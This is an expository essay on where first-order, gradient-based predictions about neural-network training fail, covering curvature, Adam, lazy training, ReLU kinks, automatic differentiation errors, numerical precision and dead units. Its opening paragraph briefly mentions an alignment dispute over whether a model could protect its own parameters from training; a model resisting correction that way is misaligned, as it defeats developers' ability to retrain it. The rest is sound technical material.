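# Where First-Order Reasoning About Training Breaks Down

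## What the gradient predicts, and under what conditions

First-order reasoning about training means predicting how training will change a machine-learning model from the gradient alone, treating the loss as linear near the model's current parameters. Engineers reason this way when they choose how large a training step to take, as researchers do when they estimate which training examples gave a model some ability. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, the same reasoning underlies a dispute over whether a model could protect some of its own parameters from training. First-order predictions are often right, but they sometimes fail.

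### From parameters to an update

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The smallest version of GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, has 124 million of them. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model does on some data. For a language model, it is high when the model assigns low probability to the words that came next. Training changes the parameters to reduce the loss.

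The partial derivative of the loss with respect to one parameter is the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter moves slightly and all the others stay fixed. If the partial derivative for some weight is 3, raising the weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003. The gradient is the list of all these partial derivatives, one for each parameter. As a vector in parameter space, it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

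Nudging 124 million parameters one at a time would mean running the model at least 124 million times. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient with one forward pass and one backward pass. The software stores the intermediate results as it runs the model forward, then works backwards from the loss with the chain rule, reusing at each layer the derivatives it has just computed for the layer above. Backpropagation is one form of automatic differentiation, in which software computes derivatives by applying the chain rule to each operation in a program.

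Gradient descent then moves the parameters a short way against the gradient:

θ(new) = θ − ηg

Here θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient, and η (eta) for the learning rate, a small positive number that the developer picks. At each step, developers usually compute the loss on a minibatch, a small random sample of the data, rather than on all of it. The minibatch's gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient on the full data. This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). With SGD, "the loss fell" is ambiguous, because a step that lowers the loss on one minibatch can raise it on the rest of the data.

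### What the straight line leaves out

The Taylor expansion gives the loss after a small move d away from the current parameters:

L(θ + d) = L(θ) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd + smaller terms

The term g·d is the sum of each partial derivative times the change in its parameter. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and its term accounts for how the loss curves along the step. First-order reasoning keeps g·d and drops every term after it.

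Now let the move be a gradient descent step, so that d = −ηg. The textbook chapter *Gradient Descent* works this out for a single parameter and finds a predicted fall of η times the slope squared. *Predicting Block-Coordinate Performance via Cross-Curvature* (2026) gives the version for many parameters, with the second-order term included:

change in loss ≈ −η‖g‖² + (η²/2) gᵀHg

where ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared partial derivatives. The predicted fall is proportional to η and the correction to η². Halve the learning rate and the predicted fall halves, while the correction shrinks to a quarter. Dividing one term by the other shows how small a step has to be. If c is the curvature of the loss along the direction of the gradient, the correction is a fraction ηc/2 of the predicted fall. So no learning rate is small in itself, only small compared with 1/c.

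For example, suppose training starts at θ = 1 on the one-parameter loss L = 5θ². The loss there is 5, and the slope and second derivative are both 10.

| Learning rate | θ after the step | Fall the gradient predicts | Second-order correction | Real fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the prediction is off by a twentieth. At 0.2 it is impossible, since a fall of 20 from a loss of 5 would leave the loss at −15, and 5θ² is never negative. The gradient correctly gives the slope at θ = 1 as 10 and the direction of the minimum as left, but the step overshoots the minimum and lands at θ = −1, where the loss is again 5. The next step would return to θ = 1. Course notes from Duke University explain geometrically that a step in the steepest downhill direction always lowers the Taylor approximation,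 but whether it lowers the real function depends on the step's length.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People use the gradient to predict which way the next update will move the parameters, what that move will do to the loss, and where many such moves will lead. It predicts some of these better than others.

For plain gradient descent, the computed gradient determines the direction of the next update exactly, because the update is that gradient times a constant. Even at the learning rate of 0.2, θ moved by exactly the −2 that the formula gives, and only the prediction about the loss was wrong. Most failures of first-order reasoning likewise concern either the effect on the loss or where training ends up. Arguments go wrong when they treat the answer to one question as the answer to another. For example, someone shows that a parameter's gradient is zero, so the next step won't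 change it, and concludes that training never will. Or someone shows that the model depends heavily on a parameter and concludes that gradient descent must be changing it.

To first order, a training step on one example changes the loss on another by −η times the dot product of the two gradients, so the loss falls if the gradients point in broadly similar directions. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) used this approximation in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* to divide credit for a model's performance among its training examples, and checked it on GPT-2. They took random subsets of a minibatch, applied a plain gradient step for each, and compared the real change in loss with the predicted one. The first-order prediction was generally off by less than 5% at a learning rate of 0.001 and by less than 10% at 0.0001. Adding the second-order term brought the errors below 2% and 4%.

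The error should shrink as the learning rate falls, but here it grew. The paper attributes this to numerical error, which is large relative to the tiny change in loss that a tiny step produces. The averages also leave out the most extreme 20% of cases, to exclude those where the loss hardly changed. With those reservations, the first-order prediction is accurate for one ordinary training step of a real language model.

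### The conditions

A first-order prediction about training can need up to six things.

- A derivative exists at the current parameters. Networks often contain kinks, and sometimes jumps, where it does not.
- The software returns that derivative. Automatic differentiation follows the operations in the program, and at some points the number it returns is not the slope of the function that the program computes.
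- The derivative is not zero. Where it is zero, the first-order prediction is "no change", and whatever actually happens to the loss depends on the terms that the prediction dropped.
- The step is small relative to the curvature. Lecture notes from Princeton University (2018) turn this into a recipe, in which a bound on the Hessian sets the learning rate and guarantees progress towards a point where the gradient is close to zero.
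- The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, applies the gradient unaltered.
- The slope stays similar over the run. A forecast for one step can do without this, but a forecast for a thousand steps made from the starting point cannot.

The condition on the optimiser usually fails in practice, because most developers of language models train with Adam or a close variant. When it fails, the gradient may not predict even the direction of the next update. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of recent squared gradients. It moves the parameter by −η·m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A parameter whose gradient is zero on this step can still move, because m includes gradients from earlier steps. Dividing by √v also cancels most of the gradient's size, so two weights with steady gradients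 of 100 and 0.01 move about equally far.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, measured how this affects predictions. They estimated how much individual training examples would change the loss, then compared the estimates with the changes after real Adam steps. When they treated the raw gradient as the step, the correlation was only 0.11 to 0.84, depending on the comparison. When they used Adam's actual step in the same first-order formula, it was above 0.99. The first-order approximation was therefore sound, and the error came from using the wrong step.

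### When the prediction holds for a whole run

The linearised regime is the best-understood case in which first-order reasoning holds for an entire training run. The linearised model replaces the model's outputs, as a function of its weights, with their first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights. The loss may still curve, and its gradient still shrinks as the errors shrink, but the outputs respond to each weight in the same way throughout training. With a squared-error loss, one can then calculate the whole course of training in advance from derivatives at the initial weights.

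*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) points out that any smooth model and its linearisation follow nearly the same path at the start of training. The paper calls training "lazy" when the two paths stay close until the end. This happens when the loss can fall a long way before the derivative of the model's outputs changes much. Multiplying the outputs by a large constant is one way to achieve this, because tiny changes in the weights are then enough to fit the data.

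Making a network very wide has a similar effect. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proves that, with a squared-error loss and a learning rate below a critical value, the gap between a network's outputs and those of its linearisation shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. Each weight hardly moves, but there are so many that their small movements add up to a real change in the output. In experiments, a wide residual network (a standard image-recognition design) stayed close to its linearisation throughout training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (2019) adds that, in the limit of large width, the change in a network's output at each step is exactly proportional to the learning rate, which helps to explain why the linear picture holds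 even when steps are fairly large. Its proof covers networks without nonlinearities, and extends to networks with smooth nonlinearities under a further assumption.

Less of this carries over to the networks people actually use than the theorems might suggest. When Chizat and colleagues trained a widened residual network on CIFAR-10 normally, it classified 91.0% of test images correctly. The same design classified only 56.7% correctly when forced into the lazy regime, well below the 84.2% reported for a simpler linear method built on random features. This was partly because the linearised network trained badly, reaching only 55.0% on its training images, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to linear models in general. But it suggests that networks that perform well owe much of their performance to leaving the lazy regime. This is compatible with the close agreement that Lee and colleagues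 found, since they chose widths and learning rates at which a network stays near its linearisation. Width alone also doesn't force a network to be lazy. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) describes other infinite-width limits in which training is not lazy, and which can outperform the lazy ones.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, looks more promising because the weights have less far to move. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty that keeps the weights closer to their pretrained values. On a sentiment-classification task, the distance between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of its linearisation was 1.7 under the strongest penalty and 3.4 under the weakest. With no penalty it was 2.8, so strengthening the penalty did not always reduce the distance.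 Developers can therefore encourage linearity in fine-tuning but cannot assume it. This matters for methods that rely on linearity, such as the one in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), which uses a first-order expansion between two states of a model, such as before and after fine-tuning, in scoring how much individual training samples degrade its safety. The error in such an expansion grows with the square of the distance between the two states.

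Weights can follow nearly straight paths during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a language model attempts problems, often in mathematics or programming, and a program checks the answers. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to the path of each weight over such a run. For more than 70% of the weights, the line accounted for over 0.7 of the variation, compared with a typical 0.4 in supervised fine-tuning of the same base model. The paper attributes this to noisy rewards, which make individual updates point in many different directions, so that most of the differences cancel and a steady drift remains.

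Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, used the regularity to skip most of a run. They extrapolated the final version of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the first 75 of 500 steps. It scored 71.6% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 71.5% for the fully trained model. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the extrapolated version scored 87.4% and the fully trained one 88.5%. These forecasts relied on an observed stretch of training, which averaged out the noise of many updates, and a single gradient at the first step would not have been enough.

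## Activations with kinks and the derivatives software returns for them

A first-order prediction needs a derivative, and many networks have parameter values at which none exists. The usual cause is the activation function, the nonlinear function that a layer applies to each number it computes. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

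ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Each unit in a ReLU network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, usually adds its own bias parameter, and applies ReLU to the total, called the pre-activation. ReLU has slope 1 when the pre-activation is positive (the unit is active) and slope 0 when it is negative (the unit is inactive). At exactly zero, the graph has a kink and ReLU has no derivative. The loss can therefore have a kink at any weights that make some unit's pre-activation exactly zero on some training example.

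ReLU has no derivative at 0, but training software has to return some number there. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all return 0. Other kinked operations raise the same problem, and many of them can be written using ReLU. For example, |x| equals ReLU(2x) − x, and *Numerical influence of ReLU’(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) gives similar formulas for maxima, minima and medians. Not every network has kinks. GPT-2, for example, uses GELU, a smooth function shaped much like ReLU.

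### Slopes at a kink

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. At a kink in a convex function, many lines touch the graph without rising above it anywhere, and the slope of each is a subgradient. At 0, the subgradients of |x| are all the numbers from −1 to 1, and those of ReLU are all the numbers from 0 to 1. With several parameters, a vector g is a subgradient of f at the point p if, for every other point q,

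f(q) ≥ f(p) + g·(q − p)

Network losses are rarely convex, and a nonconvex function can have points with no subgradient under this definition. For example, −ReLU(x) is flat to the left of 0 and falls to the right. A line through the origin needs a slope of at least 0 to stay on or below the left half, and a slope of −1 or less to stay on or below the right half. No line does both, so −ReLU has no subgradient at 0. Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues (2025) use this function in *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* to show why most optimisation theory leaves out even the simplest ReLU networks. That theory assumes either a smoothly varying gradient or some form of convexity, and −ReLU has neither at 0.

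The Clarke subdifferential avoids this problem by using nearby gradients instead of supporting lines. It contains every limit of gradients taken along a sequence of differentiable points approaching the given point, and all weighted averages of those limits. For ReLU at 0, the gradient is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so the Clarke subdifferential is the interval [0, 1]. For −ReLU it is [−1, 0]. Where the gradient exists and varies continuously, the Clarke subdifferential contains only that gradient. The definition works for any function whose slopes stay bounded near each point, because such a function has a gradient almost everywhere.

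A member of this set, called a Clarke subgradient, may not indicate how to lower the loss. The set for −ReLU at 0 contains 0, which is the value the software returns. Gradient descent on −ReLU therefore stays at 0, although any move to the right would lower the loss.

### Steps that raise the loss or never settle

Even for convex functions, a step against a subgradient can raise the loss however short it is. Let f(x, y) = |x| + 2|y| and start at (1, 0), where f is 1. The vector (1, 2) is a subgradient there, since 2|y| has every slope from −2 to 2 at y = 0. A step of size t against it, with t no larger than 1, leads to (1 − t, −2t), where

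f = (1 − t) + 2 × 2t = 1 + 3t

First-order reasoning predicts that the loss will fall by t times the squared length of the vector, or 5t. Instead, the loss rises by 3t. With a smooth function, a small enough step fixes this, but here a smaller step doesn't help because the rise and the predicted fall shrink in proportion.

The vector (1, 0) is also a subgradient at this point, and a step against it lowers the loss to 1 − t. Which subgradient training uses can depend on how the programmer wrote the function. If the code computes |y| as ReLU(2y) − y, and the software takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, it returns −1 as the slope of |y| at 0. The gradient it returns for f is then (1, −2), and a step against that gradient again raises the loss to 1 + 3t.

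The bad step does make progress in another sense. With t = 0.1 it ends at (0.9, −0.2), where the loss is 1.3, but the squared distance to the minimum at (0, 0) has fallen from 1 to 0.85. This holds for convex functions in general. If p is the current point and m the minimum, then

(squared distance after) = (squared distance before) − 2t g·(p − m) + t²‖g‖²

Setting q = m in the definition of a subgradient gives g·(p − m) ≥ f(p) − f(m), and the right-hand side is positive whenever p is not a minimum. A short enough step along −g therefore always ends closer to m, even if it raises the loss. The effect of one step on the loss is a poor guide here to where many steps lead.

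With a fixed learning rate, gradient descent on |x| eventually stops getting closer to the minimum. The slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, so every step has the same length. From x = 0.25 with a learning rate of 0.1, the position moves to 0.15, then 0.05, and then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05 forever. On a smooth bowl, the slope shrinks near the bottom, so the steps get shorter. The second-order correction does not capture this difference, because the second derivative of |x| is zero wherever it exists.

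The standard remedy is to shrink the learning rate over time, though slowly enough that the steps could still add up to any distance. Learning rates of 0.1, 0.1/2, 0.1/3 and so on have this property. The bounces around the minimum then shrink along with the steps.

### Why the chain rule breaks

The software returns a valid generalised slope in all these examples. It doesn't always do so, because automatic differentiation works through a program one operation at a time, and the usual rules for combining derivatives can fail at kinks.

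The derivative of a sum of smooth functions is the sum of their derivatives. For Clarke subdifferentials, this rule generally holds only as an inclusion. Every Clarke subgradient of the summed function is a sum of subgradients, one from each function, but many other such sums may not be subgradients of the summed function. The chain rule weakens in the same way.

Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, discuss a simple case:

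ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The program ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x, because the second term is zero for positive x, and for negative x the first term is zero and the second is −(−x). Its slope is therefore 1 everywhere, but both terms have a kink at x = 0. Each term has the Clarke subdifferential [0, 1] there, so adding one element from each can give any value from 0 to 2. If the software uses s as the slope of ReLU at 0, it returns 2s for the program. The usual choice of s = 0 gives 0, and s = 1 gives 2. Only s = 1/2 gives the correct slope here, and it need not do so for other programs.

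The software goes wrong because it treats the two kinks separately. When x is slightly above or below 0, exactly one of the two terms is active. With s = 0, the software differentiates as if both were inactive, a combination that no value of x near 0 produces.

Such an error can stop training. Suppose the loss is (w − 1)² and the program computes w as ReLU(w) − ReLU(−w). At w = 0 the true slope is −2, but the software returns 0, so plain gradient descent started there never moves. Started anywhere else with a suitable learning rate, it moves toward w = 1. The false zero occurs only at w = 0, so a slight change to w would be enough to let training proceed.

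At a kink, the derivative that software returns can fall outside the Clarke subdifferential. Lee and colleagues give the example ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(−x), whose slope is ½ to the left of 0 and 1 to the right. Every Clarke subgradient at 0 is between ½ and 1, but the software returns 0. They also describe a contrived program that has a kink at every number the machine can represent, so automatic differentiation gives a wrong slope at every input.

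### Conservative fields

Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, explain why training works despite these errors. They use a weaker definition of a derivative, which keeps only one property of the gradient, that adding up slopes along a path gives the total change in the function.

A conservative field for f assigns to each point p a set of vectors D(p). Along any continuous path p(t) that has a well-behaved velocity, it must satisfy

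rate of change of f = v · (velocity of the path)

for every vector v in D(p(t)), at almost every moment t. The "almost" allows exceptions that take up no time in total. Integrating slopes taken from the field then gives the true change in f, and the total around any closed loop is zero. The definition adds some technical conditions, such as that the vectors stay bounded near each point.

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) shows why a wrong slope at 0 does not change the integral along a path. Suppose the field contains only 1 at every x other than 0, and both 0 and 1 at x = 0. A path that passes through 0 spends no time there, so the extra value adds nothing to the integral. A path that rests at 0 has zero velocity, so the product of slope and velocity is zero whichever slope is used.

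Bolte and Pauwels prove that a conservative field contains only the ordinary gradient at almost every point. For every function that has a conservative field, the Clarke subdifferential is one, and it is the smallest whose sets are convex. Conservative fields also obey the chain rule that Clarke subdifferentials lack, so if each operation in a program uses a slope from a conservative field, backpropagation computes a member of a conservative field for the whole program. At a kink, automatic differentiation may therefore return a value that isn't a Clarke subgradient, but that value still belongs to a field with the path property.

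Lewis and Tian (2021), in *The structure of conservative gradient fields*, describe the extra vectors for semi-algebraic functions, which are functions that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities can describe. The parameter space of such a function can be cut into finitely many smooth pieces that fit together neatly, such as open regions, the surfaces between them, and the edges where surfaces meet. Any semi-algebraic conservative field consists of Clarke subgradients plus vectors perpendicular to the piece that contains the point. Inside an open region, only the zero vector is perpendicular to the region, so the extra vector is zero. On a surface where the loss has a kink, any extra vector is perpendicular to the surface. The returned vector therefore gives the right rate of change for a move along the kink, but may give the wrong one for a move away from it.

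In one dimension a kink is a single point, and every number counts as perpendicular to a point, so the software can return a badly wrong derivative there. Lewis and Tian mention the formula (ReLU(−x) + x) − ReLU(x), which always equals zero, but TensorFlow returned a slope of 1 at x = 0.

Bolte and Pauwels use conservative fields to prove that the loss converges when stochastic gradient descent uses the vectors that backpropagation returns, even at kinks. The proof assumes, among other things, that the parameters stay bounded and that the learning rate shrinks towards zero. The endless bouncing on |x| shows why a fixed rate isn't enough. The theorem covers nearly every loss used in deep learning, because these losses belong to the class of "tame" functions, which Bareilles and colleagues explain at length. The class includes semi-algebraic functions and many built with exponentials and logarithms,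 but excludes, for example, curves that oscillate infinitely often within a finite interval.

Convergence in this sense is a modest guarantee. The resting points are those where an average of vectors in the field is zero. These include maxima and saddle points as well as minima, and also false resting points like w = 0 in the example above, where the loss has a slope of −2. The theorem also describes only the long-run limit of training and doesn't guarantee that the next step will reduce the loss.

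The known general methods for computing a true Clarke subgradient require much more computation than backpropagation when a program has many parameters. *On the Complexity of Nonsmooth Automatic Differentiation* (Bolte, Boustany and colleagues, 2022) shows that backpropagation finds a member of a conservative field using a fixed multiple of the computation needed to run the program, however many parameters there are. For the best Clarke subgradient methods in the paper's comparison, that multiple grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The paper also proves that finding two different Clarke subgradients of a ReLU program at a given point is NP-hard, as is deciding whether the program has a derivative there, so no efficient algorithm is known for either problem.

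### What bias parameters fix

Lee and colleagues prove that if every unit in an ordinary network has its own bias, automatic differentiation returns the true derivative wherever one exists. Where none exists, it returns a Clarke subgradient, provided that the slope chosen at each kink is a limit of nearby slopes. For ReLU, 0 and 1 meet this condition, but ½ does not.

Adding biases to the earlier example shows how this works:

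ReLU(x + a) − ReLU(−x + b)

When x, a and b are all zero, both units are at their kinks, as before. But a and b can now vary independently, and lowering both makes both units inactive. The function is constant in that region, so its gradient there is zero. The zero that the software returns is therefore the gradient in a neighbouring region, and the function of all three parameters does have a kink at this point.

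The proof for larger networks uses a similar idea. Changing a unit's bias can move that unit's input across its kink without changing the other units in its layer. If the network's output still has a derivative at the kink, the output's derivative with respect to that unit must be zero there. Backpropagation multiplies the unit's slope by this zero, so any choice of slope gives the same result.

The theorem also limits the share of representable parameter settings that lie on kinks. That share is at most the total number of kinks in the activation functions divided by the number of values each parameter can take. For a network with a million ReLU units and 32-bit parameters, which can take about 4.3 billion values, the bound is about 0.02%. With 16-bit parameters, which can take at most 65,536 values, the bound for the same network exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

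These results don't cover many practical networks. Convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, usually share one bias among many outputs, so they don't meet the condition. The theorems also exclude max pooling and connections that skip past a ReLU, and the correctness theorems apply to one input at a time. Most importantly, the theorems assume the software computes without rounding errors.

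### Landing on a kink

In exact arithmetic, training would almost never land on a kink. The kinks of a ReLU network lie on surfaces of lower dimension than the parameter space, so they have zero volume in it. Bertoin and colleagues prove the stronger result that, with random initial weights and a random learning rate, the value chosen for ReLU'(0), the slope at the kink, never affects training with probability one.

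In one experiment, copies of a small network were trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the same initial weights and minibatches. One copy used ReLU'(0) = 0 and another used 1. Their weights were identical until step 65, when a unit's pre-activation was computed as exactly zero and the runs diverged. A third copy, also using 0, stayed identical to the first, which rules out stray randomness as the cause.

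Computers store numbers with limited precision, by default 32 bits in the main deep learning libraries, so a result very close to zero can be rounded to exactly zero. A small range of values can therefore land on the kink, which in exact arithmetic is a single point. To measure the effect, *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* drew random weights for a fully connected MNIST network and checked whether setting the derivative at zero to 0 or 1 changed the gradient on at least one minibatch. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (Boustany, 2024) examined MaxPool, an operation common in image networks that keeps only the largest value in each small window and has kinks where two or more values tie for largest. It drew 1,000 sets of random weights for VGG11, a convolutional network, and compared two ways of handling ties on CIFAR-10.

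| Precision | ReLU: random weights affected | MaxPool: random weights affected | MaxPool: minibatches affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 32 bits | 40% | 100% | 46.67% |
| 64 bits | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Bertoin and colleagues found that, across the networks they tried at 32 bits, the choice of ReLU'(0) affected between about 10% and 90% of weight settings. A setting counts as affected if even one minibatch is, and fewer than 1% of the minibatches tested were affected. When the choice did matter, the two gradients typically differed at 32 bits by about 25 times the length of the gradient computed with ReLU'(0) = 0. The effect grew with the width and depth of the network and the amount of data.

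These numbers don't contradict the 0.02% bound. Lee and colleagues point out that the affected share was zero when the software computed in 64-bit precision, even with 32-bit parameters. So the extra zeros come from rounding during the computation, which their theorems leave out, not from the limited set of values a parameter can take.

When all four values in a MaxPool window are equal, a library normally assigns the whole slope to the first, giving (1, 0, 0, 0). Splitting it equally, as (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), is just as legitimate. Ties are common in images, where whole patches can have the same brightness. In an initial test on a small convolutional network at 32 bits, Boustany found that the two rules never gave exactly the same gradient. The difference was only about as large as ordinary rounding error in 98.78% of cases, but much larger, mostly around 0.001, in the other 1.22%. For the 32-bit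 figures in the table, he therefore counted a difference only if it exceeded the largest one he saw when running identical code twice on a graphics processor, where the order of additions can vary. The MaxPool shares depend on that threshold, so they aren't directly comparable with those for ReLU.

The evidence suggests that the derivative software returns at a kink rarely changes how well the trained model performs. Bertoin and colleagues originally reported, based on two runs, that using 0 instead of 1 for ReLU'(0) raised test accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by more than 10 percentage points. They published an erratum in 2023 that, according to Boustany, reported a considerably weaker effect on learning.

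His own training experiments support the same conclusion. He blended the two MaxPool rules with a weight β, where 0 gives the library's rule, 1 gives equal sharing, and larger values exaggerate the difference between them. With ten random starts per setting, VGG11 trained well at 16 bits for β of 0, 1, 10 and 100, and became unstable above 1,000. At 32 bits, training could become unstable at 10,000, but batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, stabilised it. No library would use a β close to that large. For realistic choices, he found no effect on training loss or test accuracy, even though different choices can send the weights along different paths.

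### Stepping across a kink

Training crosses kinks far more often than it lands on them, because landing requires a pre-activation of exactly zero, while crossing requires only that its sign change during a step. The MNIST network that diverged at step 65 had 2,128 hidden units and used minibatches of 128 images, so each minibatch produced about 272,000 pre-activations. Suppose these follow a standard normal distribution and a step shifts each by 0.001. About 110 of them would then change sign. Each sign change switches a unit on or off for one image, which changes that image's contribution to the gradient.

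Here the software can return the correct derivative and the prediction can still fail. Consider the loss

L(w) = 2 − w + 3 ReLU(w − 1)

At w = 0.9 the ReLU term is inactive and the slope is −1. With a learning rate of 0.3, gradient descent moves to w = 1.2, and the first-order prediction is that the loss will fall by 0.3. Instead it rises from 1.1 to 1.4, because the ReLU term switches on at w = 1 and changes the slope to 2. Higher-order Taylor terms wouldn't help, because every higher derivative at 0.9 is zero and an inactive unit contributes nothing to any derivative, however close it is to switching on.

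In large networks, averaging over many examples softens the effect of kinks. Suppose a loss averages |w − a| over many examples, with the kinks a spread evenly between −1 and 1. For w in that range, the average is very nearly (1 + w²)/2, which is smooth. Halving the step then roughly halves both the number of kinks crossed and the distance travelled past each one, so the total first-order error falls to about a quarter, as it does with ordinary curvature. First-order predictions can therefore work well for small steps even in a network with many kinks.

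The Hessian can miss this curvature entirely. In the averaged example, the second derivative of each term is zero wherever it exists, so software would report zero curvature at almost every w, although the bowl has a curvature of 1. Averaging helps less when a few units have large effects, or when one step switches the same unit on or off for many examples at once. At the extreme, a step makes a unit inactive on every training example, and its weights then receive no gradient from the data that could reactivate it.

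## Flat regions where a parameter matters but its gradient is zero

Suppose a ReLU unit has one input x, which always lies between 0 and 1, and computes

ReLU(wx + b), with w = 1 and b = −10

The pre-activation lies between −10 and −9, so the unit outputs 0 for every input. A slight change to w or b leaves the output at 0, so the gradient for both is exactly zero. The weight that carries the unit's output to the next layer also has a zero gradient, because it multiplies 0. Researchers call a unit dead when it outputs 0 for every input.

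The zero gradient means only that an infinitesimal change to w or b has no first-order effect on the loss. The bias may still matter, since with b = 0 the unit would pass x on to the next layer, where it might be needed. The gradient doesn't reflect this because the output doesn't change at all until w or b has risen by more than 9.

Nor does it mean that w and b will stay where they are. Weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step whatever the gradient, moves them both. If it multiplies each by 0.999 per step, then after n steps w = c and b = −10c, where c = 0.999ⁿ, and the pre-activation is

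c(x − 10)

This is negative for every x below 10, so equal decay never revives the unit. Exempting biases from weight decay, as many developers do, doesn't help either, since w shrinks towards 0 while b stays at −10. Decaying b alone would revive the unit after about 2,300 steps, when b rises above −1.

Training can also revive the dead unit if x comes from an earlier layer, because changes to that layer can move x outside its original range. The dead unit sends no gradient back to that layer, but other units that use x do. If the resulting updates raise x above 10 on some training example, the dead unit becomes active and w and b can receive a gradient again.

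### Saturation, depth and multiplication by zero

The sigmoid function squeezes any number z into the range between 0 and 1:

s = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) has slope s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at z = 0 but only about 0.000045 at z = 10, where the unit is called saturated. In 32-bit arithmetic, s rounds to exactly 1 once z exceeds about 17, so software that computes the slope as s(1 − s) returns exactly zero.

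The softmax function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, saturates when one probability is close to 1, meaning that small changes to the scores barely change the probabilities. Whether this stops learning depends on the loss. Language models usually train on −log p, where p is the probability they assign to the correct word, and the derivative of this loss with respect to that word's score is p − 1. This derivative is near −1 when the model is confidently wrong, so the model can still learn. When the model is confidently right, the derivative is near 0, and rounding can make it exactly 0, which matters in grokking. A softmax in the middle of a network has no logarithm to cancel the saturation, so it can block learning even when the model is wrong.

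In reinforcement learning, the reward can be flat too. GRPO, a common method for training language models, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, none is above average and the gradient is zero. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports this in collapsed runs, where the gradient vanished once every answer in every group was wrong, even though different weights would have produced better answers.

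Gradients can also shrink before reaching the early layers, because backpropagation multiplies at least one factor per layer. In a network with 20 sigmoid layers, the slopes, each at most 0.25, contribute a factor of at most 0.25²⁰, or about 10⁻¹². An active ReLU avoids this because its slope is 1, but a layer whose units are all inactive blocks the gradient completely. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) notes that one dead layer makes the whole network dead.

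*The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* (2020) cites a proof that networks whose initial weights come from a symmetric distribution start out dead in the limit of infinite depth. For example, with symmetric weights and no biases, each unit has an even chance of being inactive on a given input. A layer of four units blocks the input when all four are inactive, which has probability 1/16, so the chance of the input getting through 100 such layers is about 0.2%. A layer of 1,000 units almost never blocks an input at the start of training, so this is mainly a problem for deep, narrow networks.

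With Adam, a tiny gradient and a zero gradient have very different effects. Adam divides out most of a gradient's size, so at the common setting ε = 10⁻⁸, a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ still produces a nearly full-sized step. A steady gradient of 10⁻¹² produces a step about one ten-thousandth of full size. A gradient of exactly zero produces no step once the running average of earlier gradients has faded.

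Multiplication by zero is often the shortest-lived cause of a zero gradient. Suppose a model predicts au, the target is 1, and the loss is (au − 1)². At a = 0 and u = 2, the gradient for u is zero because a multiplies it, but the gradient for a is −4. One step at a learning rate of 0.1 moves a to 0.4, which gives u a gradient of −0.16, so the prediction that u will not move is right for only one step. If a and u were both zero, neither would move, because both gradients are zero at that saddle point.

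### How often units die and whether they recover

ReLU units are normally inactive on many inputs. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, trained variants of two popular convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. In layers without skip connections, units generally ended up active on fewer than half of the inputs, and this share tended to be smaller in layers closer to the output. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, adds that units often go dead for a while but rarely stay dead for a whole training run.

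Recovery is less common when the training targets keep changing. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) studied agents that learn to play Atari games by predicting future rewards. These agents compute their training targets from their own predictions, so the targets shift as they learn. The share of dormant neurons, defined as those with an average activation of zero, rose throughout training, and most neurons that went dormant stayed dormant. To test whether the shifting targets were responsible, they trained a network on CIFAR-10. The number of dormant neurons fell when the labels were fixed but rose when the labels were repeatedly shuffled, jumping at each shuffle.

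Removing the dormant neurons did not hurt the agents' performance, but periodically resetting them improved it. So neurons that contributed nothing to an agent's current performance could still contribute to what it learned next.

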